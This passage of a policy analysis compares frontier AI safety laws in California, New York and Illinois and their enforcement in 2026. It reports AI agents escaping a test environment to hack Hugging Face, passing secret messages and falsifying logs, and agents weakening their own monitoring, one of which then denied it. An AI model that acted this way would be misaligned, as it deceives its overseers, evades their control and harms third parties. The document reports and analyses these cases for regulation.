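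The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Illinois does not license these auditors or approve them in advance. An accountancy firm that has worked with such experts might qualify, as might a specialist safety organisation that knows how to run an audit. Opponents in California had objected that the field had no agreed standards, and the Illinois act does not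 supply any.

To protect the auditor's independence, the act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different firm the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. Audits of company accounts have the same weakness. The audit report must at least disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

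The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and public statements. The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have the authority to do their job. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection fall under other sections, so the audit covers them only where the company has made promises about them in its framework.

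An auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe or whether the framework is strict enough. Suppose Stonebrook, the hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue, promises to test every model before release for its ability to help make biological weapons. An auditor could find from the test records that staff had skipped one model. If Stonebrook had promised only to "consider appropriate testing", the auditor might have nothing to report. The audit requirement that California dropped would have made auditors identify passages too vague to check, but the Illinois act does not.

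The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the report. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The developer keeps the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit.

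A signed report that a large developer failed to follow its framework carries no penalty in itself, but it could lead to one, because the attorney general can sue over the failure and the report would be good evidence.

### Employees, penalties and start dates in Illinois

Illinois also requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with the same updates for employees and directors as in California. As in California, covered employees are only those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They can also report directly to the state, including through the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

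Illinois protects employees outside the safety team better than California does. Its general Whistleblower Act already covers workers who warn a government agency of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. SB 315 adds protection for any employee who reports a violation of the new act in good faith. An engineer on another team could therefore report a dangerous capability with some protection against dismissal. It is unclear how much this helps staff who work in another state.

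The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For Stonebrook, $3 million would be 0.15 percent of annual revenue. Failing to have the audit done or to report an incident counts as a violation. Registration works much as in New York, with the same charge of $1,000 a day, but companies must renew it every year.

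The act also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, which preempts rules by Chicago or any other local government.

Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, including registration, incident reporting and the whistleblower rules. The safety framework and audit requirements take effect on 1 January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives the field about a year and a half to develop the expertise needed for audits. The later date for the framework should matter less, because California already requires large developers to publish one.

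The Illinois act sets no later start date for transparency reports, so the requirement appears to apply from 2027. From then on, a large developer's reports must include summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, in a machine-readable format. Illinois will not require the framework until a year later, and the act does not specify what a developer without one should include in the meantime.

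### The three laws compared

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026). The laws differ mainly in how quickly companies must report, whom they report to, and whether anyone independent checks what they publish.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
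| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
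| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Anonymous reporting channel inside the company | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | Any duty in the act that the federal standard covers |
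| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

New York and Illinois follow California in letting only the attorney general sue for the main penalties, and only large frontier developers face them.

### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose that Stonebrook sells a frontier model throughout the country and also uses it for its own research. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its security staff find that the model has been falsifying the records it sends to the company's monitoring software. Nobody had set this up as a test, and the logs show that the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody has been hurt. The event meets the definition of a critical safety incident in all three states, and the company has these deadlines:

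- **New York:** 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, to the office in the Department of Financial Services
- **Illinois:** 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, to the emergency agency and the attorney general
- **California:** Tuesday 16 March, to the Office of Emergency Services

If the logs also contained signs that someone was about to be killed or seriously injured, each law would give Stonebrook until 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March to warn the police or another suitable authority.

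The rules on when the reporting period begins could widen the gap. If Stonebrook's lawyers spend the week investigating and conclude on Friday that the event qualifies, the company could argue that it discovered the incident that day, which would move its California deadline to 20 March. But this argument would not help in New York or Illinois if Monday's logs were already enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In that case, Stonebrook would have missed both deadlines a day before its lawyers finished, and each state could seek up to $1 million for a first violation.

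A sensible company would therefore build its procedure around New York's 72-hour deadline and reasonable-belief standard. Stonebrook has to decide by Thursday whether the event is a critical safety incident, and its answer will also apply in California, which uses the same definition and requires much the same information in a report. Stonebrook could legally wait another 12 days before telling California, but it would gain little, because New York may share its report with other governments. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share these reports securely.

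The 72-hour procedure would also cover an incident discovered through a customer in a state with no frontier law. A company could hardly use a slower process for such incidents, because the model is the same and New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. Illinois's reporting duty does not contain that geographic limit.

The Illinois audit will probably affect other states in a similar way. Developers have little reason to write a different safety framework for each state, so an auditor hired to satisfy Illinois law will usually examine the same framework that the company must follow in California and New York. California's attorney general could use the published report to start a case under SB 53, and the Illinois audit would then provide some of the verification that California's legislature gave up.

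Some duties add up across states. Registering in New York does not register a company in Illinois, so Stonebrook would have to pay both states' fees and keep both lists of owners up to date. This takes money and staff time, but not much for a company with $2 billion in revenue.

### When a federal rule can take the place of a state one

All three laws contain a federal-equivalence clause, which lets a company meet a state duty by following a comparable federal standard. In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reporting. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's reporting rule and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It can be a statute, a regulation or a guidance document, and it need not require reports to the state.

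California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office decide what qualifies, and both would do so by regulation. A developer that uses New York's clause must still send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. The clause spares the company from following two sets of reporting rules, and the copies keep New York informed.

Illinois has a broader clause on federal standards, with a stricter test for approving them. A company that follows an approved federal standard complies with the whole act to the extent that it meets that standard. But the standard must match the Illinois approach to catastrophic risk and must require independent audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting. A federal law that required 72-hour incident reports but no audits could therefore meet the California and New York tests and still fail the Illinois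 one. The test is in one respect stricter than the state's own law, which requires an audit that does not directly cover incident reporting. The state's emergency agency decides whether to approve a standard, in consultation with the attorney general.

No state appears to have recognised a federal standard. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and Congress has passed no law that requires frontier developers to report these incidents or undergo audits. The June 2026 order offers a voluntary framework for early government access to models. That framework does not cover incident reporting, so it would probably need to add a reporting standard to qualify even in California.

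If a federal agency did issue suitable guidance, the clauses could let state attorneys general enforce it, even if it were voluntary at the federal level. In New York and Illinois, a company that chooses to follow an approved federal standard violates state law if it then fails to meet that standard. The federal government could also use the clauses to reduce duplicate reporting without preempting state law, but it would have to adopt duties roughly as strict as the states'.

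A separate Illinois bill would have the state defer much further to outside rules. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) in February. Unlike SB 315, it would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that the developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided the developer published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet those conditions by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

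### A national standard without Congress

The three laws are so similar that some lawyers and companies argue the country already has a national standard in practice. Hochul described New York's law as part of a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states (quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, on the grounds that developers of frontier models will operate both in these states and everywhere else, and so will apply the three states' rules nationwide.

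OpenAI is pursuing a strategy that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another until their laws work like a national rule, according to Terms.Law (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* credits California with the basic disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding independent verification. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes the plan as a fallback while federal legislation stalls. It also reports that Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate who had condemned Newsom's veto of SB 1047, was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed the Illinois approach, including its audits.

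Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork in the same laws. The differences in deadlines, registration and audits partly support this view, but a company can obey all three laws at once, usually by following the strictest. The stronger reason to expect a patchwork is that states keep adding duties. New York added a regulator to California's rules, and Illinois then added an audit requirement.

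Some supporters of regulation want states to keep extending the California model. Terms.Law attributes to Anthropic a "ratchet" approach, in which each state can go further than the last and so raise the standard for the whole industry. In Massachusetts, Anthropic has supported language in a bond bill that would require leading AI companies to hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk, with enforcement by the attorney general. These evaluators would assess the risk itself, not only whether a company has kept its promises.

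New York may also expand its AI oversight before its current law has produced any results. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed auditors and potentially limit the computing resources that AI companies use. Spangler reported in September that Hochul had suggested the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". OpenAI warns that the country risks "policy creep" and a real patchwork of state laws without discipline about what belongs in them.

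So far, the evidence favours the claim of a de facto standard. The Illinois definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match New York's almost word for word, and no company has to break one state's law to obey another's. However, any large state can raise the standard. This works reasonably well for deadlines and disclosure, where a stricter rule means some extra work for companies but doesn't require them to change their products.

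It would work less well for some of the newer proposals. If several states licensed their own auditors, a developer might need a separate audit for each state, or an auditor licensed in all of them. The effects of a limit on computing power would be harder to confine to one state. A developer would have to obey the limit everywhere, keep its larger models out of the state or stop doing business there, so one legislature could set research policy for the whole industry. The federal objection to states regulating beyond their borders would therefore be much stronger against such a limit than against a 72-hour reporting rule.

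### California's bills for 2027

California's 2026 legislative session focused largely on particular uses of AI, such as employment decisions and chatbots, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). Early in the next session, on 7 December 2026, legislators introduced proposals aimed at AI developers, including AB 1, which concerns independent auditors, and SB 27, which would limit the computing power used for AI research.

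AB 1 takes up auditing again, after SB 53 lost its audit requirement in September 2025. One of the main objections then was a shortage of qualified auditors. That objection is weaker now because the largest developers will need auditors for Illinois from 2028, whatever California decides. SB 27 would depart further from SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which mostly require companies to disclose and follow their own plans. None of those three limits how much computing power a company may use or what research it may do.

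Both bills are only proposals, so neither binds developers. California's constitution ordinarily requires the legislature to wait about a month before acting on a new bill, so committees are unlikely to hear either one before January 2027.

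## What the state disclosure duties have produced so far

SB 53 was the only one of the three frontier laws in force during 2026. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a company was publicly accused of breaking it for the first time. In February the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the model was the first to reach OpenAI's "high" rating for cybersecurity risk.

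At that rating, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It concluded from proxy tests and the judgement of its internal safety advisers that the model lacked such autonomy, though it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this.

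The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate who later welcomed OpenAI's support for the Illinois law, wrote that he did not find the documents ambiguous.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework, which SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, no company was publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53.

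### What the companies published

The large developers mostly restated policies they already had. xAI published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025 and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September, both before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 but said that much of it reflected practices it had followed for years under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

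These documents set thresholds in different ways. Google's defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities as high or critical, and Anthropic also uses tiers. The August 2025 xAI document set numerical limits. A model could pass only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a public test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Outsiders can check these limits more easily than a judgement about capability, but the MASK limit still allowed a model to lie in 49 percent of cases.

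The companies also promise different precautions. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated high, and also during development if the model is rated critical. Google ties its capability levels to recommended levels of security for model weights and reviews its other safeguards before release. xAI relied heavily on training models to refuse dangerous requests and on filters to block such requests.

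When SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had promised the most outside evaluation. Its voluntary policy called for a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its main procedures. Illinois will require a similar review from 2028. OpenAI and Google left the use of outside evaluators largely to their own discretion.

xAI listed emergency steps such as contacting the police, cutting off users and shutting a system down. Google said it would aim to inform the government if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. SB 53 added a fixed deadline and a state office for reports, both of which the voluntary policies lacked, but only for the few kinds of incident it defines.

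OpenAI's documents changed most visibly. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, identifies as the policy that SB 53 requires. OpenAI promised in it to assess each new model for four risks and assign a tier from one to three for each:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
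- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

California probably accounts for only part of this change. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same four risks, including harmful manipulation, which is not in California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI says the document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements", while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

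OpenAI and Anthropic each have a document for regulators alongside an older voluntary policy. This could weaken the law. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the act, so a stricter promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable. The company could still be penalised for making a false statement about keeping that promise.

### The missing risk tiers

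In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Forlini found that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in the published documents for its major releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. For GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI had instead published assessments under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and pointed to its published safety frameworks and system cards.

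This allegation is easier to check than the one in February. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its framework. Even if it assigned them privately, it still had to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. OpenAI could argue that the Preparedness assessments served the same purpose. That argument is weakest for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the assessments do not cover, and which had just become the most prominent danger after OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July.

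OpenAI told the public that Astra had reached "critical", the highest cybersecurity rating in its Preparedness Framework. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company also said it had paused some internal work on the model until it could improve security. This was useful information about a dangerous capability, but it came through a rating system that OpenAI had created before SB 53.

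Both allegations came from an outside group that compared a company's promises with its other publications. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. An outsider can notice that a system card is missing a section, but cannot tell from the card whether the company skipped a test or misreported its result.

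### What the companies told the state

California runs a secure website where developers can report critical safety incidents and submit their summaries of risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which introduces the website, does not include the number of reports or summaries received. No developer is publicly known to have filed an incident report.

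The public may learn little more in 2027. CalMatters (2025) noted that the state may redact information that companies call trade secrets from its reports to legislators and the governor. The first annual summary will be anonymized, and if it lists no incidents, readers will not know whether none occurred or companies failed to report them.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said at a hearing on 10 August that "it’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The hearing followed an incident that many people had expected the law to cover.

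### Testing the law against the agent incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed test environment. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the models used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

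The models ran as a large group of agents, which are copies of a model that take actions on a computer without step-by-step instructions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their activity logs. KQED reported that Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

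Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident clearly do not apply, because they require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, and nobody has reported any. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the attack comes close to this because it involved falsified logs.

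The law exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so that exception probably does not apply. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Hundreds of agents evaded control and attacked another company, which is the sort of conduct the definition describes, but the damage was far from catastrophic, so a regulator could reasonably decide either way. METR's report appeared in late August, after Snow had testified, so its findings about the logs give the state a reason to re-examine the incident.

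Other incidents fit the definition less well. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In October OpenAI described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

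| Incident in 2026 | Critical safety incident under SB 53? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Arguable, though the state says no | Agents falsified logs, but the increase in catastrophic risk is open to dispute |
| Breach of the Australian Medicare portal | Probably not | No known death, injury or deception of OpenAI |
| Hijacking of a German website by agents | Probably not | No known death, injury or deception of OpenAI |
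| Agents' administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems | Not on that fact alone | The law would also require injury, or deception that raised catastrophic risk |
| Agent that weakened monitoring and denied it | Arguable | It deceived OpenAI, but the increase in catastrophic risk is uncertain |
| Agent that weakened monitoring without a false denial | Probably not | No known deception |

Even the arguable cases count only if the model exceeded the law's compute threshold, and the public cannot confirm whether these models did.

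If the Medicare breach had qualified as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had to tell California within 15 days, but SB 53 would not have required it to tell Australia. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January, will shorten the deadline but cover the same four kinds of incident, so a company may still not have to report a similar breach.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI developers report every security breach. Having some threshold is reasonable, since an office that received reports of every minor failure might overlook a serious one. But the current threshold depends mostly on how much harm an incident has already done, so it excludes near misses, which regulators could use to prevent something worse. Senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047, which did not require an incident to have hurt anyone, would have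 covered the Hugging Face attack.

Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate only events between 26 June and 13 July. It had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An auditor under the Illinois law could ask for records that such an agreement excludes, at least where they relate to the company's compliance with its framework.

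### The attorney general turns to older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He announced a lawsuit on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

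The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control, but failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications, and by refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

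Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* includes no reply. The allegations remain unproven.

Bonta's choice of laws makes sense because SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties but does not provide for court orders. Under the nuisance and unfair competition laws, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. These older laws also cover conduct that caused no physical harm and did not have to be reported to the state. But SB 53 bans some of the same behaviour, including misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk and failure to follow a published framework. Evidence from this lawsuit could therefore support a later case under SB 53.

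During the investigation, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that an official who can demand records can learn much more than the public does from voluntary disclosure.

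### What a fine would cost

The maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was above $20 billion at the end of 2025. If OpenAI earned $20 billion in 2026, the maximum penalty would be 0.005 percent of its revenue, or about 26 minutes of sales. The actual share is almost certainly smaller, because OpenAI's revenue has been growing quickly.

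The total fine would depend on how a court counted violations. If it counted one violation for each of the three releases without risk tiers, the maximum would be $3 million. If it counted the four missing tiers in each release separately, the maximum would be $12 million, or 0.06 percent of $20 billion. A fine of 1 percent of $20 billion would require at least 200 violations.

These amounts are small compared with the cost of the precautions. OpenAI said stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in August. A company that cared only about money would not take such precautions to avoid a $1 million fine.

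Reputation gives companies another reason to comply, though the evidence of how much it matters is mixed. The February complaint drew press coverage, but OpenAI then published three releases without the tiers it had promised. The Hugging Face attack seems to have had more effect. A month later OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The request may have helped the company reassure regulators and investors, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observed.

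Investors matter most to a company that sells or plans to sell shares to the public, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements about serious risks. A published framework gives shareholders specific promises to compare with what the company did.

Later liability is probably the largest financial threat. California's unfair competition law limits penalties to $2,500 per violation, but courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person deceived, and OpenAI has many customers. A victim of a future attack could also cite a broken safety promise as evidence of negligence. But lawyers who foresee such cases will advise companies to promise less.

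### Who can speak up

Enforcement depends heavily on employees because outsiders see so little. Winshell argued that SB 53's late amendments left only an illusion of whistleblower protection because they narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The incidents of 2026 support part of this criticism. The new protection covers only a company's own safety staff, but the first people to notice an agent behaving strangely may be engineers who run experiments or outside investigators such as those from METR.

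According to a CalMatters transcript, Wiener told legislators that the September amendments had "streamlined and simplified" the bill's safety disclosures. That answers the complaint about paperwork better than the complaint about whistleblowers. A better reply to Winshell is that other employees who report a violation can still rely on California's older whistleblower law. But the Hugging Face attack may not have violated any reporting duty, so an engineer who warned about something similar could not be sure of that protection.

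There are no figures yet on whether employees have used the new protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the attorney general must send the legislature an anonymized summary of employees' reports each year from 2027.

### Gaps in implementation

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026) is a guide to implementing SB 53. It identifies several choices California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the level of detail matters, because a more precise framework would have left less room for argument about what OpenAI had promised.

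Ziosi and colleagues want better evaluation and incident reporting. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly. Much of this research would happen inside companies before any release, when the public learns the least under SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues still regard the law as a critical first step.

The state will have to compete with the companies for people who can do this work. Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three experts who led Newsom's working group, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has gone to OpenAI.

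OpenAI's proposal addresses one of the gaps. In August it asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules a year earlier. The $500 million revenue threshold would limit this problem if legislators applied it to the new duties too.

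Anthropic went further in October, writing to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Later that month, Bauer-Kahan's committee held a second hearing, on the outcomes of SB 53, and she promised a comprehensive package of bills for the next session.

In its 2026 session, California also passed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognised framework for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). State recognition could help ease the shortage of qualified auditors.

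## How the executive branch has tried to displace state AI laws

President Trump signed the December 2025 order three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order directs federal agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws. The Justice Department can sue a state, the Commerce Department can withhold grants, and two independent commissions can adopt policies or rules that might override state law. It also calls for the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

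### What the order sets out to do

The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) sets a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Until Congress creates one, the administration is to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws.

In the order, Trump complained about the patchwork of state rules and also that states increasingly require companies to build ideological bias into their models. The only state law the order names is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump wrote might force models to give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. The order does not mention SB 53, frontier models or catastrophic risk.

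It does not define "onerous" either, so officials could decide that any duty to publish a safety framework is too burdensome, or they could accept the California legislature's view that SB 53 is light-touch. Two passages do suggest that laws like SB 53 are among its targets. The Commerce Department must identify state laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

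The order's carve-outs limit only the bill that the president's advisers were told to draft. They do not stop the Justice Department from suing over a state law on an exempted topic, such as child safety. The other exempted topics are data centres and other computing infrastructure (except for general permitting reforms), a state's own purchase and use of AI, and topics to be decided later. Frontier safety is not on the list, so the order does not prevent the proposed bill from overriding state frontier safety laws.

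| Instrument | Legal basis given in the order | Deadline | What it could do to a frontier law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department lawsuits | The Constitution and existing federal regulations | Task force by 10 January 2026 | Block it, if a court agrees |
| Commerce Department list of onerous laws | A statute on the department's telecommunications functions | 11 March 2026 | Nothing directly |
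| Conditions on broadband money | The statute that created the broadband programme | 11 March 2026 | Make it costly for the state to keep |
| Conditions on other federal grants | None named | None | Suspend enforcement, if the state agrees |
| FCC disclosure standard | None named | 90 days after the list appears | Replace its disclosure duties |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | The federal ban on deceptive business practices | 11 March 2026 | Very little |
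| Draft bill | None needed | None | Nothing until Congress acts |

LawAI, a legal research institute, found the signed order extremely similar in substance to a draft that leaked in November 2025. State legislators therefore had a few weeks' warning. Hochul approved the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order.

### The AI Litigation Task Force

The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. The founding memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), makes the attorney general or a designee the chair. Members come from several parts of the department, including the Civil Division and the Office of the Solicitor General, which represents the federal government in the Supreme Court. The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy.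 It consults the president's advisers on AI, science, economics and law about which laws to challenge.

The policy may determine which laws the Task Force picks, but to win in court the Task Force has to show that a law is illegal, not merely burdensome. The grounds listed in the memo are unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce, preemption by existing federal regulations, and any other legal ground. Preemption is a weak argument against the frontier laws because Congress has enacted no comparable duties for them to conflict with. A challenge would probably have to rest on the Constitution itself.

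A successful lawsuit would have a more direct effect than anything else in the order, because a court could stop a state attorney general from enforcing a law, perhaps within months if it granted a preliminary injunction. But the memo does not change any company's duties or name any state law to be challenged.

In April, technology companies and state legislators were still waiting to learn which laws the Task Force would challenge, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The Task Force is not publicly known to have sued California, New York or Illinois over their frontier laws, although California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by December 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI brought the best-known court cases over state AI laws, but those cases concern other statutes.

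### The list that did not appear

The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. It had to identify onerous laws and those the Task Force should consider challenging. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel unconstitutional disclosures. The department could also identify state laws that promote innovation.

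The Commerce Department does not appear to have published the list. Axios reported on 24 April that the department had not completed or announced it. On 22 June the Washington Legal Foundation wrote that the list was still unpublished, and that the Justice Department was the only agency to have met its deadline under the order. Some online reference pages say the list came out on 11 March, but they seem to have mistaken the deadline for the publication date.

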